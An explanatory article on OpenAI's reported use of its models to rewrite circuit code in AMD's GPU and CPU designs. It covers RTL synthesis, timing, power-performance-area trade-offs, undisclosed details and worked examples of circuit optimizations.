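# OpenAI's model-written circuit changes in AMD's flagship GPU and CPU designs

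## How does circuit code become a chip, and what does PPA measure?

On 18 November 2026 OpenAI reported, in *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, that its models had rewritten circuit code for AMD's flagship graphics processor and improved power, performance and area by up to 14%. OpenAI said, according to Webindia123's *AI models deliver up to 14% chip design gains in AMD collaboration* (2026), that AMD had also verified single-digit percentage gains on parts of its next flagship central processor and had included some of the graphics-processor changes in a design it sent for manufacturing.

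A graphics processing unit (GPU) applies the same arithmetic to thousands of numbers at once, which suits images and AI models. A central processing unit (CPU) runs a program's general instructions in a few streams and is designed to finish each stream quickly.

Engineers write GPUs and CPUs as code, and a chain of programs called electronic design automation (EDA) tools turns that code into a layout of transistors and wires. AMD gets many of these tools from Synopsys. Two pieces of code can do the same job but produce circuits that differ in speed, size and power draw.

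### From code to standard cells

Chip designers write at the register-transfer level (RTL), which means that the code states what a circuit stores and what it computes in each cycle of a clock. AMD's RTL is in the language SystemVerilog. Cornell's *ECE 6745 Section 1*, a handout from a university course in chip design, takes as its example a registered incrementer, a circuit that stores an eight-bit number and adds one to it. Without its reset and its test code, such a circuit comes to three lines:

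```
always_ff @(posedge clk)
  held <= in;
assign out = held + 1;
```

The register `held` stores a new value each time the clock signal rises. The adder computes `held + 1` continuously, without waiting for the clock. Cornell's students connect four of these circuits in a row to make a four-stage pipeline. A number comes out four clock cycles after it enters, increased by four, so the pipeline's latency is four cycles.

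The students first simulate the code to check that it does what they intended. The next step is synthesis, which automatically translates the RTL into a network of standard cells. A standard cell is a small ready-made circuit, such as a logic gate or a one-bit register, and a cell library lists the delay, area and power of each. Cells in a library usually have the same height so that they fit together in rows. Many come in several strengths. An AND gate with wider transistors, for example, switches faster but uses more area and power. The synthesis tool reads the RTL, the library and a target clock period (1 nanosecond in Cornell's example), and produces a netlist, which is a list of cells and the connections between them. In a homework solution from Washington State University, a four-bit adder became 21 cells of five types with a total area of about 25 square micrometres.

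The plus sign in the code can be built as several kinds of adder, and the synthesis tool picks one according to how tight the clock target is. The simplest is a ripple-carry adder, which works like addition on paper. Each one-bit adder takes two bits and a carry from its neighbour, and it passes on a carry if at least two of the three are 1. The last bit has to wait for all the others, so an n-bit adder takes n times as long as a one-bit adder, according to Washington State University's *Arithmetic Circuits*. Faster designs, such as carry-lookahead and prefix adders, use extra gates to work out the carries in groups. *Logic Synthesis*, by Harris, Stine and colleagues, gives the delay of a fast adder as roughly 1.9 + 1.4 × log₂(n), in units of one typical gate delay. Going from 32 to 64 bits doubles the delay of a ripple-carry adder but raises the fast adder's delay only from 8.9 units to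 10.3.

This freedom has limits, because the tool starts from the structure that the designer wrote. *GRADE-RTL* (2026) compared versions of one controller circuit, some written by language models, that had all passed a functional check. It synthesized them with the same cell library and constraints. The smallest used 899 cells, 4,329 square micrometres and 0.138 milliwatts. The largest used 6,794 cells, 27,382 square micrometres and 1.284 milliwatts, about six times the area and nine times the power. Both met the clock target with the same margin. Bad code accounts for much of that range, so rewriting professional RTL is unlikely to make nearly as large a difference.

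### The clock and the critical path

The clock is a signal that switches between 0 and 1 at a steady rate, and the registers take in their new values on its beat. Between one beat and the next, a value has to leave a register, pass through the logic and settle at the next register. Three delays add up: the time the first register takes to put out its value, the time the logic takes, and the setup time, a short interval before the next beat in which the value must already hold still. The clock period cannot be shorter than their sum, so

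f_max ≈ 1 / (register delay + logic delay + setup time).

Markovic (2011), in *HDL & Logic Synthesis*, works through the timing of an adder behind a register. The register takes 157 picoseconds, the adder 311 and the setup 82, for a total of 550 picoseconds and a top frequency of about 1.8 gigahertz. Given a tight timing target, the synthesis tool produced a carry-lookahead adder. If a rewrite cut the adder's delay by 10%, the period would fall by 31 picoseconds to 519, but the frequency would rise by only 6%, because the register delay and setup time would not change.

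A real design has a great many paths between registers, all on the same clock. The slowest of them is the critical path, and it sets the limit for everything else on that clock. A timing tool computes the slack of every path, meaning the time to spare before the deadline; negative slack means that the value arrives too late and the circuit does not work at that speed. (The tool also looks for values that arrive too early and overwrite the previous one, and it allows for the clock reaching some registers later than others.)

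Harris and colleagues synthesized a small version of their whole teaching processor, Wally, for a clock period of 3.03 nanoseconds, or 330 megahertz. The critical path went through 37 levels of logic and took 0.15 nanoseconds too long. In all, 710 paths were too slow, and fixing the critical path would have helped the others only where they shared its gates. The synthesis tool can speed up slow paths by using faster cells. Where this is not enough, Harris and colleagues advise the designer to go back to the RTL and simplify the logic or move some of it to another pipeline stage.

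### From cells to tape-out

A netlist specifies which cells a circuit has and how they connect. Place and route then determines where the cells sit and how the wires run between them. In Cornell's *ECE 6745 Section 2*, students begin with a floorplan, a square outline in which the cells should fill 70% of the space. The place-and-route tool puts the cells in rows, runs power and ground lines along them, and then draws the signal wires in layers of metal. Larger designs with registers also need a clock tree, a branching network that carries the clock signal to every register.

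Wires have resistance and capacitance, so they slow signals down and consume power. The tool extracts these values from the finished layout, and the engineers run timing analysis again. The results are much more accurate than those from synthesis, which relied on estimated wire lengths. A gain measured after synthesis can shrink after layout, for example if the new version needs longer wires, so it matters at which step a gain was measured.

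The students then simulate the circuit again with the delay of every gate and wire included. The four-stage incrementer passes its test at a clock period of 1 nanosecond but fails at 300 picoseconds, because the adder doesn't finish before the setup time begins. The simulation also records how often each wire switches, which the power analysis uses. Commercial teams repeat the timing analysis for several "corners", combinations of manufacturing variation, temperature and voltage, because a chip has to work in both hot and cold conditions.

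Cornell's *ECE 6745 Lab 7* describes the two remaining checks of the layout. The design-rule check compares the shapes with the factory's limits, such as the minimum width of a wire and the minimum gap between two wires. The layout-versus-schematic check extracts the circuit from the layout and compares it with the netlist. A team that has rewritten existing RTL must also prove that the old and new versions behave alike, which is called equivalence checking. After sign-off, the formal approval at the end of all these checks, the team sends the layout to the factory as a GDS file. This step is called tape-out. Bring-up, the first laboratory testing of the manufactured chip, comes months later.

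AMD goes through the same kinds of steps on a larger scale. Synopsys (2026) lists RTL simulation, formal verification, floorplanning, routing and sign-off for AMD's Instinct MI455X, an AI GPU. The simulator is VCS, which Cornell's students also use on their incrementer. AMD also ran models of the design, with up to 20 billion gates, on emulators, which are machines that imitate a chip before it exists.

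### Power, performance and area

In the simplest sense, performance is clock frequency, which is how Harris and colleagues define it for synthesis. Schaumont also counts throughput, the number of results per second, and latency. Improving one of these measures can worsen another. Splitting the logic in Markovic's adder into two equal halves with a register between them means each stage needs 157 + 155.5 + 82 = 394.5 picoseconds, so the clock can rise from 1.8 to about 2.5 gigahertz. The circuit then delivers more additions per second, but each addition takes two cycles, or 789 picoseconds instead of 550, and the extra registers use area and power.

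Power has two components. Switching power is the cost of charging and discharging the circuit as its signals change:

P_switching ≈ activity × capacitance × voltage² × frequency.

Activity is how often a signal changes; a signal that rises or falls once every cycle has an activity of ½. Capacitance grows with the number and size of the cells and the length of the wires. Switching power is proportional to the square of the voltage, so cutting the voltage by 10% saves 19% of that power if the frequency stays the same. The other component of power is leakage, a small current that flows through transistors that should be off, even when the circuit is idle. Leakage has become more important as transistors have shrunk. For a fast 32-bit adder, Harris and colleagues report 18 nanowatts of leakage in a 130-nanometre manufacturing process and 1,060 in a 28-nanometre one, while the energy of a single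 addition fell from 685 femtojoules to 82.

Area is the space a circuit takes up on the chip. It is a guide to cost, because a factory gets more small chips than large ones out of the same disc of silicon. It is also a rough proxy for power, because fewer and smaller cells usually mean less capacitance.

Designers can nearly always improve one of power, performance and area by giving up some of another. In figures from Harris and colleagues, the smallest 32-bit adder takes about a third of the area of the fastest one and a third of the energy per addition, so it is the better choice when the extra speed isn't needed. Gaining the last few per cent of speed can take a particularly large amount of extra area and power. In a comparison that Mastorakis co-wrote, a Kogge-Stone adder (a well-known fast prefix design) had 5.2% less delay than one that a synthesis tool built from the same 28-nanometre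 library, but the tool's adder was smaller and used less power.

The trade also works in the other direction. If a rewrite shortens the critical path and the product does not need a faster clock, the tool can swap the fast cells on that path for smaller, slower ones, which saves area and power. Engineers may instead lower the voltage, which slows every gate but reduces power in proportion to the square of the voltage. Chip companies therefore evaluate the three parts of PPA together, and a percentage for one means little without the figures for the other two.

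The manufacturing process has to stay the same too, because changing it can improve PPA without any change to the RTL. According to Harris and colleagues, moving from the 5-nanometre to the 3-nanometre process at TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, fits 33% more into the same area and gives either 10% to 15% more speed at equal power or 25% to 30% less power at equal speed.

### Blocks, IP and baselines

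A processor is made up of blocks, such as a multiplier or a cache controller, each with a defined job and a defined interface to its neighbours. Some blocks use far more power than others. In a power report for Wally, the unit that executes integer instructions accounts for 61% of the total, and the unit that resolves conflicts between instructions accounts for 0.1%.

An IP, short for intellectual property, is a circuit design that can be used in several products. Synopsys sells IP for standard jobs such as memory, Ethernet and USB connections, so its customers can work on the private circuits that set their products apart, such as AMD's GPU IP. AMD (2024) compares the standard IP to building blocks. Designs are also reused within a single chip. AMD's Instinct MI300X has 153 billion transistors and 304 compute units, the repeated blocks that do the GPU's arithmetic.

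Engineers measure a rewritten block against its existing version, called the baseline, so the percentage change depends as much on the baseline as on the rewrite. The smallest controller in *GRADE-RTL* used 10% less area and 67% less power than the reference version, but those savings reflect the quality of the reference at least as much as that of the controller. The percentage also depends on the synthesis tool. *ARES* (2026), which tested a language-model agent on RTL, used a commercial synthesizer because, with a weaker one, the agent would have received credit for rewrites that a commercial tool makes on its own.

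The easy gains on a mature block are gone. Engineers have already shortened the critical path until many other paths are nearly as slow, so a faster clock requires improving all of them together. The synthesis tool has already tried the local substitutions. Neighbouring blocks rely on the block's interface and often on the exact number of cycles it takes, which rules out many rearrangements that would improve the block on its own. Most of the remaining changes are trade-offs, such as a little speed for a little area, and a real gain has to improve power, performance or area without an offsetting loss in another. Webindia123 reports that OpenAI measured its gains of up to 14% against baselines it described as heavily optimized.

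## Which parts of AMD's GPU and CPU designs did OpenAI's models change?

The models rewrote SystemVerilog RTL in what OpenAI calls AMD's flagship GPU IP and improved key blocks of AMD's next flagship CPU. OpenAI identified the changes by type of code and product family, and press accounts of its announcement don't name individual blocks. AMD has not confirmed which products will use the changes, according to *AI造芯真能成！一年的活5个月干完* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site 快科技.

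### The flagship GPU

OpenAI's post of 18 November covers improvements to Jalapeño, its own chip for running AI models, then the AMD work, and then two tests on open-source processors. OpenAI describes the AMD work as the Jalapeño approach applied to another company's hardware.

On the GPU, OpenAI and AMD improved PPA (power, performance and area) by up to 14% in less than five months. They measured the gain against circuits that engineers had already refined for years, according to 雷峰网's *OpenAI 联手 AMD，在旗舰 GPU 中抠出 14% 物理极限*. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called it "roughly an additional year of progress" on AMD's chip in a post quoted in *Lisa Su Says Amd News Shows 14% PPA Gain With OpenAI* (Cole, 2026).

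Brockman wrote of a chip, while the announcement refers to GPU IP, which is reusable. A team can improve an IP before anyone decides which chips will contain it. The same improved multiplier could go into a data-centre GPU and later a gaming GPU. AMD recently sent a design with some of the changes to the factory, and other chips may use the same IP later.

The reports are less clear about what kinds of circuit the models changed. Cole writes that the models proposed changes to circuits that calculate, control operations and move data, and 雷峰网 describes the rewritten RTL in the same way. But 快科技 uses almost the same words to explain RTL in general, as the layer of a design that defines how circuits compute, control and transfer data. The phrase may come from OpenAI's explanation of RTL rather than from a list of what changed. If so, the models may have worked mostly on arithmetic, as they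 did in the published Jalapeño examples, and not on every major kind of circuit in a GPU.

AMD's Instinct MI455X, a data-centre GPU, carries out the three functions in many identical units called workgroup processors. According to XPU.pub (2026), each workgroup processor has two compute units, which share local memory, a cache, instruction schedulers and data-movement hardware. The compute units do the arithmetic, the schedulers select which waiting instructions may start in each clock cycle, and the data-movement hardware brings numbers from memory and carries the results back.

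Some types of circuit are harder to rewrite than others. An adder's correct output follows from a formula, so a designer can check a new version against the formula. A scheduler tracks which instructions are waiting and what they are waiting for, so its correct output depends on earlier cycles. Data-movement circuits consist largely of queues and selectors, and must hold a value until the receiver is ready. Successful changes to schedulers and queues would therefore be stronger evidence of the models' ability than changes to adders alone. No public information connects OpenAI's work to the workgroup processor or any other particular part of the MI455X.

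### The next flagship CPU

OpenAI reported that AMD had verified single-digit percentage gains in PPA for the CPU. EconoTimes' *AMD Shares Gain 5.3% as OpenAI Reports Chip-Design Improvements* (2026) specifies that these gains were across key blocks of the processor, so they don't describe the CPU as a whole. The accounts don't give exact numbers for the CPU, and the 14% figure applies only to the GPU.

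OpenAI says AMD verified the CPU gains. The press accounts attribute the 14% figure to OpenAI without specifying who measured it, although AMD must at least have evaluated the changes it put into a design for manufacturing. None of these accounts mentions a CPU design with model-written changes going to the factory.

The 14% figure is the best GPU result, while "single-digit" covers gains across several CPU blocks, so the comparison does not show that CPUs leave less room for improvement than GPUs. If one GPU block improved by 14% and the rest by 3% to 5%, the typical gain could be much the same on both. CPUs may still leave less room, since their designers work hard to finish each stream of instructions quickly and have little timing to spare.

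Knowing which CPU blocks were changed would help show how much the gains matter. In Wally, the teaching processor, a 5% power saving in the unit that executes integer instructions would reduce the whole processor's power by about 3%, while the same saving in the unit that resolves conflicts between instructions would reduce it by only 0.005%. OpenAI calls the blocks "key", which suggests that they are important, but a block can be critical to a processor's speed and still use very little of its area or power.

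### What OpenAI and AMD have not disclosed

雷峰网 published its account on 25 November, a week after the announcement. Up to then, the press coverage contained no information on several points:

- The products. 快科技 found no official statement on which GPUs or CPUs will contain the changes.
- The blocks. The accounts give neither their names nor their share of the chip.
- The number of changes. It is unknown how many the models proposed, how many passed the checks and how many AMD accepted.
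- The division of the 14% between power, performance and area. Both Chinese accounts point out that OpenAI did not separate the three.
- The circuits before and after. OpenAI has not published the netlists, according to 雷峰网, so outside engineers can't repeat the measurements.
- The details of the search and the checks. OpenAI named Synopsys tools, but 雷峰网 notes that it did not specify the type of equivalence check or how many versions the models tried in each round.
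- The models. In its one-sentence summary of the post, OpenAI mentions GPT-6 Astra along with Jalapeño and the open-source processors, but not AMD. The work on Jalapeño began with a much older model, o3-mini, in early 2025, so it can't be assumed that the newest model wrote AMD's changes.

Some of this secrecy is normal, because AMD's competitors would learn a lot from a list of blocks that still had room for improvement, and even more from the RTL. The split between power, performance and area would reveal much less to them, and it would help readers more than any other undisclosed detail, because a 14% cut in a block's area is a very different result from a 14% rise in its clock speed.

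### Why AMD's roadmap does not identify the products

OpenAI buys AMD's Instinct data-centre GPUs, so "flagship" probably refers to that line, but neither company has confirmed this. AMD also sells Radeon GPUs for PCs, which have a separate architecture called RDNA. According to Peddie, the MI455X, which has 320 billion transistors, replaced the MI355X at the top of the data-centre range when AMD introduced it at its Advancing AI event in July 2026. The MI455X belongs to the MI400 generation, and the MI500 generation comes next.

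The first version of the MI455X is unlikely to contain the changes. AMD presented that chip in July, so its design must have gone to the factory months before. Brockman wrote in November that the design containing some of the changes had "recently been taped out", and if the work ended shortly before the announcement, it began no earlier than mid-June. The changes could be in a revised MI455X, another member of the MI400 generation, an MI500 chip or a Radeon chip. The models may also have started from the MI455X's RTL, with the improved version going into its successor.

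Outside observers have suggested RDNA 5, CDNA 5 and Zen 6 as the designs involved, all of which 快科技 describes as upcoming. However, CDNA 5 is no longer upcoming, since it is the architecture of the MI455X, according to AMD's white paper. XPU.pub reports that CDNA 5 took the workgroup processor from RDNA, AMD's other GPU line, which makes it even harder to tell which product "GPU IP" refers to.

It is just as unclear which CPU the models changed. AMD sells server processors as EPYC and PC processors as Ryzen, and the "next-generation flagship" could be the top model of either line. Both lines use cores from the Zen family, so both could benefit if the improved blocks are inside the core, but only one might benefit if the blocks are in the surrounding circuits, such as the memory controller.

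### What AMD has said

Lisa Su, AMD's chair and chief executive, responded on 18 November with a short post. Cole quotes her as proud of "these fantastic results" and of engineers from both companies "pushing the frontiers of chip design together". She gave no figures and named no product. Since she credited the engineers, the models evidently did not do the work alone, but neither company has disclosed how much the engineers contributed.

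Su's post is still useful evidence. She runs a listed company, and on the day OpenAI published its claims about the company's most important designs, she publicly endorsed them. AMD could easily have stayed silent if its engineers had disagreed with OpenAI's account. But the numbers come from OpenAI, as does the statement that AMD verified the CPU gains. The later Chinese reports add no figures from AMD.

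### The agreement between AMD and OpenAI

OpenAI is one of AMD's major customers and could become one of its largest shareholders. In October 2025 the companies agreed that OpenAI would deploy enough AMD GPUs to draw 6 gigawatts of power, roughly six times San Francisco's peak electricity demand. The deployment starts with the Instinct MI450 series and continues with later generations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the deal was in addition to the company's work with Nvidia, calling it "all incremental" (Fortune, 2025).

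OpenAI expected the first of these systems to come online in the second half of 2026, according to StorageNewsletter (2026). The systems use Helios, AMD's rack of 72 MI455X GPUs. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, reports that production of the racks has increased slowly and that the backplane, which carries signals within the rack, has had reliability problems. It attributes part of the difficulty to AMD's SerDes, the circuits that send data over fast links between chips. These circuits are largely analog, so rewriting digital RTL would do little to improve them.

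As part of the agreement, AMD gave OpenAI a warrant, the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, or about 10% of the company, for almost nothing. OpenAI can use all of it only if it buys enough computing power and AMD's share price reaches $600. EconoTimes reports that AMD closed at $530.14 on 18 November. At that price, 160 million shares would be worth about $85 billion, and the price would have to rise another 13% to reach $600. The shares rose 5.3% that day, but EconoTimes cautions that the data do not show why. Investors had also seen a report about AMD's graphics software in the game Grand Theft Auto VI.

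Both companies therefore benefit from good news about AMD's chips. Synopsys, whose tools checked the changes, also has an interest because it is working with OpenAI on a chip-design model called GPT-Synopsys, as Webindia123 reports. No one without a stake in the result has published a measurement of it. But AMD would bear most of the cost of a bad circuit. A serious fault discovered after tape-out can delay a chip by months and require another manufacturing run, and AMD seems unlikely to accept that risk for publicity. The commercial tie is a better reason to doubt that the 14% is representative than to doubt that AMD found some of the changes worth using.

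The partnership also helps explain how OpenAI's models came to work on AMD's RTL, which a chip company normally guards closely. In October 2025, OpenAI and AMD agreed to share technical expertise on their future products, continuing a collaboration that had begun with the MI300X. Su had already called OpenAI a "very early design partner" for the MI450 in June 2025, according to CRN Asia's *AMD calls OpenAI ‘early design partner’ for MI450*. OpenAI was then giving feedback on what the chip would need for training and running future models.

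By July 2026 the companies were presenting a wider partnership, which AMD called "full-stack co-design". OpenAI gave AMD early information about the direction of its models, and AMD used it to plan chips, systems and software. StorageNewsletter reports that this exchange shaped the MI400 generation and was beginning to influence the MI500. Engineers from both companies also worked on Triton, a language for writing GPU programs, and on compilers, which translate those programs into chip instructions. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, helped write GPU code.

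In the work announced in November, OpenAI's models rewrote circuits in AMD's chips. The help described in July was with deciding what the chips should be able to do and with the software that runs on them.

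## How can a language model improve a circuit that engineers have already optimized?

To improve a mature block, an engineer has to think of a rewrite, code it, show that it behaves like the old version and put it through synthesis, and the rewrite may bring no gain. 雷峰网 writes that late in a design's life, even a 1% or 2% improvement in power, performance and area (PPA) takes a great deal of engineering work. With a language model, each attempt takes much less work. In Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations that would've taken humans*, Brockman says OpenAI's approach to its own AI chip, Jalapeño, was to take components that people had already optimized "and just pour compute into it". He said the models found changes that human designers would have needed weeks to identify.

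That estimate implies that engineers could have found the same changes, but they would have had to spend weeks on each one. When a block already works, engineers usually spend that time on other work.

### The loop

OpenAI has described part of the process it used with AMD, and the rest is inferred here from common practice. *A Survey of Research in Large Language Models for Electronic Design Automation* (Pan, Zhou and colleagues) reviewed the field in January 2025, when language models were already widespread in chip-design research. One round of the loop has five steps.

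1. The model reads the block's RTL. OpenAI confirmed this for AMD, and according to 凤凰网's *AI开始优化芯片“大脑* (2026) it compared the models' analysis of RTL with that of a senior microarchitect, an engineer who plans the internal structure of a processor. The model presumably also gets the rules of the block's interface and the target clock period, because it could not judge a rewrite without them.
2. The model proposes a rewrite, in SystemVerilog. OpenAI confirmed this too.
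3. EDA tools check that the new version preserves the block's behaviour. OpenAI confirmed that Synopsys tools did this for every change.
4. EDA tools measure power, performance and area. OpenAI confirmed that these were also Synopsys tools. It did not specify whether they measured each version after synthesis or after layout.
5. The model reads the results and makes another attempt. This step is an inference for AMD.

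There is good indirect evidence for the fifth step. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) credits AI with shortening the "design, measurement, and verification loops" of the company's own chip, and the AMD work used the same approach. But an engineer may have run the tools and passed the reports to the model. The planned GPT-Synopsys model is meant to run the tools itself, read the timing violations, verification results and area report, and write the next version. This suggests that existing models do not yet do all of this reliably.

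The reports make the fifth step useful because the model can use them to find what to change. If a rewrite fails the behaviour check, the tool can usually produce a counterexample, a sequence of inputs for which the old and new versions give different outputs. If the rewrite is correct but too slow, the timing report lists the gates along the slowest path. The model might find that the multiplication now finishes early and that the rounding logic after it has become the critical path, so rewriting the multiplication again would not make the circuit faster. The reports and the RTL are all text, so a language model can work on them directly.

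Each round uses computing time and tool licences. Compiling the code takes seconds, synthesizing a block can take minutes or hours, and a full layout takes longer, so teams normally run the fastest tests first and lay out only the best candidates. 雷峰网 considers these demands the main obstacle to routine use of the method, because the model will waste expensive verification and layout runs unless it learns from the reports which directions are hopeless.

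Synthesis results shift slightly with changes that should not matter, such as renaming signals or reordering lines of code. If a model tries hundreds of versions and keeps the one with the best score, part of that score is luck. Engineers can guard against this by repeating the synthesis with different settings and completing the layout before they accept a change.

### What synthesis leaves in place

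The synthesis tool is very good at simplifying the logic between two sets of registers, but it mostly leaves the registers themselves unchanged. By default, every register must hold the value the RTL specifies in each cycle, even if that value is never visible outside the block.

Cornell's four-stage incrementer shows how much this can matter. Instead of adding one in each stage, the following code adds four at the end, with the same results and the same latency:

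```
always_ff @(posedge clk) begin
  held1 <= in;
  held2 <= held1;
  held3 <= held2;
  held4 <= held3;
end
assign out = held4 + 4;
```

One adder has replaced four. It is also smaller, because adding 4 never changes the two lowest bits of a number, so only the other six need logic. An ordinary synthesis run would not find this version, because the original RTL requires the second register to hold the input plus one, and here it holds the input itself.

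However, the new circuit's output can differ from the original's just after a reset. If the reset sets all the registers to zero, the original circuit outputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 before the first real result arrives, while the new one outputs 4 four times. To match the original exactly, the new registers have to start at 0, 255, 254 and 253, since eight-bit numbers wrap around to 0 after 255. A test that ignores the first few cycles would miss the difference.

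Many synthesis tools can shift registers forwards or backwards through the logic to even out the delays, an option called retiming. But retiming keeps the operations the designer chose, and teams often restrict it because it makes the circuit harder to compare with the RTL.

The tool also has to produce correct logic for combinations of register values that never occur. For example, a four-bit counter might run from 0 to 9 and then start again. The obvious circuit for recognizing 9, which is 1001 in binary, compares all four bits. Checking only the first and last bits is enough, because the only other numbers with a 1 in both places are 11, 13 and 15, and the counter never reaches them. The tool can't assume this from the logic alone. A designer or a model can, based on how the counter works, but someone then has to prove that the circuit can't reach 11, 13 or 15 from its reset state.

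AMD's flagship GPU is unlikely to contain waste as obvious as four redundant adders. The remaining waste in a mature block is harder to see because it depends on how the arithmetic, registers and control logic fit together. Removing it may require changing all three at once. The synthesis tool can then optimize the new structure as thoroughly as it did the old one.

### Four kinds of change and their costs

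According to 雷峰网, OpenAI described four kinds of change from the work on Jalapeño: using different logic for the same calculation, moving work between pipeline stages, sharing hardware among several operations, and storing less data between stages. OpenAI has not disclosed which of these the models used on AMD's designs.

Changing a circuit's arithmetic logic can shrink it without changing its registers. Long multiplication of two eight-bit numbers produces eight rows of bits to add up. Booth encoding roughly halves the number of rows by processing the bits of one number in overlapping groups. It needs extra gates to work out the contents of each row, so it may not save area in a small multiplier. A commercial tool can choose between such methods itself when the RTL contains a plain multiplication sign. But designers sometimes write out the rows by hand in floating-point units, and the tool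 then mostly has to keep the method they chose.

Floating-point numbers, which store a fixed number of digits and a scale, restrict these changes further. The circuit rounds after each operation, so changing the order of operations can change the result even when the algebra is the same. With four significant digits, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 1,001. A rewritten circuit has to produce the same rounded results as the original and treat infinities, error flags and the special value NaN ("not a number") exactly as before.

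Moving a pipeline boundary can raise the clock speed without changing how the circuit does its arithmetic. In Markovic's example, the adder takes 311 picoseconds, and the register delay and setup time add 239 to every stage. Suppose an existing design puts 200 picoseconds of the adder's logic in one stage and 111 in the next. The slower stage needs 439 picoseconds. With an even split, each stage needs 394.5, so the clock can run 11% faster at the same latency of two cycles. But the number of bits that cross the boundary depends on its position, so the even split may need more registers.

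Removing the boundary saves all of its registers and one cycle of latency if the whole calculation fits into one clock period. The neighbouring circuits may also need changes if they are built to collect the result two cycles after sending the numbers.

Two operations that never happen in the same cycle can share one piece of hardware, with selectors at its inputs to choose which operation's numbers go in. This saves area only if the hardware removed is larger than the selectors added. For two 32-bit additions, sharing removes 32 one-bit adders in the simplest design but adds 64 one-bit selectors, two for each bit position. A one-bit adder is about twice as large as a selector in a typical cell library, so sharing saves almost no area. Sharing a simple 32-bit multiplier saves much more, because it removes roughly a thousand one-bit adders and still adds only 64 selectors.

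Sharing also adds delay. The selectors lengthen the path, and the numbers may have to travel to a unit further away, which requires longer wires with more amplifying cells (buffers) along them, so the saving may disappear once the circuit is laid out. If both operations are sometimes needed at once, one of them has to wait.

Storing less data between stages saves registers, which are among the larger standard cells. It also saves clock power, because the clock signal rises and falls at every register in every cycle, even when the stored value stays the same, unless the designer has added logic to switch it off. A designer can store a short code instead of the longer signals derived from it, or recalculate a value instead of carrying it along, but this takes extra logic and time in the later stage. Some registers also hold a result until the next circuit is ready to accept it. Without them,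 a new result could overwrite the old one.

### An illustration with sixteen products

These changes interact, and an example adapted from 雷峰网 lets us count their effects. The example circuit, which is not one that OpenAI changed, multiplies sixteen pairs of eight-bit integers and adds the 16-bit products. AI chips perform this operation, called a dot product, in enormous numbers. Adding the sixteen products takes fifteen additions, whatever the order.

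The simplest arrangement is a chain, which adds the second product to the first, the third to that sum, and so on, so its longest path goes through all fifteen additions. A balanced tree adds the products in eight pairs at the same time, then the eight sums in four pairs, the four sums in two pairs, and the last two sums together, so its longest path has only four additions. A fast adder of this width takes 7.5 to 8 gate delays, according to the formula from Harris and colleagues. If each addition starts only when the one before it has finished, the chain takes about 118 gate delays and the tree about 31.

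The numbers are integers, so both arrangements give exactly the same total. One disadvantage of the tree is that it needs longer wires, because its last levels have to combine sums from opposite ends of the circuit. In a chain, each adder can sit beside the next.

A commercial synthesis tool may well turn the chain into a tree by itself if all fifteen additions lie between the same two sets of registers. It has much less freedom once the RTL places a register among them. The number of bits in that register depends heavily on its position, because each level of the tree halves the number of values and makes each one only a bit wider:

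| Position of the register | Values to store | Bits to store | Additions before it | Additions after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the multipliers | 16 of 16 bits | 256 | 0 | 4 |
| After the first level | 8 of 17 bits | 136 | 1 | 3 |
| After the second level | 4 of 18 bits | 72 | 2 | 2 |
| After the third level | 2 of 19 bits | 38 | 3 | 1 |
| After the fourth level | 1 of 20 bits | 20 | 4 | 0 |

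Suppose the original design has its register directly after the multipliers. Moving the register to after the second level of additions reduces the stored bits from 256 to 72, so the circuit has 184 fewer one-bit registers for the clock to drive. The stage after the register gets faster because it does two additions instead of four. But the stage before it now has to complete two additions as well as the multiplication, which adds about 15 gate delays.

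Whether this is an improvement depends on how much time the multipliers' stage had to spare. If it had 15 gate delays, the circuit gets smaller and uses less power at the same clock speed. If it had only 8, there is room for one addition, and the register can move only to the first level, which still saves 120 bits. A faster multiplier could then let the register move to the second level. Changing the arithmetic and the pipeline together can therefore help more than making each change separately. Engineers who improve one thing at a time can miss a good combination, because a faster multiplier alone would not have raised the clock speed if the four additions after it were the critical path.

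### Jalapeño's circuits

The best published evidence for these methods comes from Jalapeño, which OpenAI designed with the chip company Broadcom for inference, the running of trained AI models. OpenAI's models joined the design work in early 2025, starting with o3-mini, a small reasoning model. (凤凰网 names GPT-4o, probably by mistake, since other accounts give o3-mini.)

The models changed circuits in two parts of the chip, the vector unit and the matrix unit. In the vector unit, which applies an operation to a whole list of numbers, they changed circuits for floating-point addition and multiplication, converting numbers between formats, combining a list into one value, and special functions. In the matrix unit, which multiplies large matrices, they changed circuits for low-precision dot products, like the one in the sixteen-product example.

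OpenAI published figures for two circuits. A rewritten multiplier has about 15% less standard-cell area after synthesis, and its latency fell from two cycles to one. A rewritten adder is also about 15% smaller and still takes two cycles.

The model reduced both the multiplier's area and its latency, rather than trading one for the other. Doing the multiplication in one cycle removes the registers in the middle, which may account for some of the saved area. It also puts the whole multiplication on a single path between registers, so either the logic was already fast enough for the clock or the model made it faster. Without the netlist, outsiders can't tell how the new multiplier adds its rows or handles its carries, and without power figures they can't tell whether it uses less power.

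A one-cycle latency helps most when the next operation is waiting for the result. It matters little for a long list of independent multiplications, because a pipelined multiplier can deliver one result per cycle with either latency. The adder kept its latency, so its saving must come from smaller logic, a register position with fewer bits to store, or both.

OpenAI estimates that the models' changes reduced total standard-cell area by about 13% in the vector unit and 10% in the matrix unit. If the 15% saved in the individual circuits was typical, the rewritten circuits made up nearly nine-tenths of the vector unit's cell area and two-thirds of the matrix unit's. Alternatively, the models changed less of each unit and saved more than 15% in some circuits that OpenAI has not described. Either way, the models saved area in more than a couple of selected circuits. Standard-cell area excludes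 the chip's large memories, so the whole chip shrank by a smaller percentage, if it shrank at all. OpenAI writes that the optimized arithmetic circuits let the team fit more computing performance into the chip, which suggests that the team used the saved area for more hardware.

Jalapeño was an easier starting point than AMD's GPU in that engineers had worked on its design for months rather than years. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) report in *OpenAI Jalapeño* that design work began in mid-2024 and that tape-out came about 16 months after OpenAI hired the first team members, so probably in late 2025. The path from the initial RTL to tape-out took roughly nine months (ServeTheHome, 2026), so engineers must have written the first RTL around the beginning of 2025, at about the time they began using o3-mini. Even if people had already optimized the components, as Brockman said, a 15% saving on a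 circuit in such a new design is less surprising than the same saving would be in AMD's GPU.

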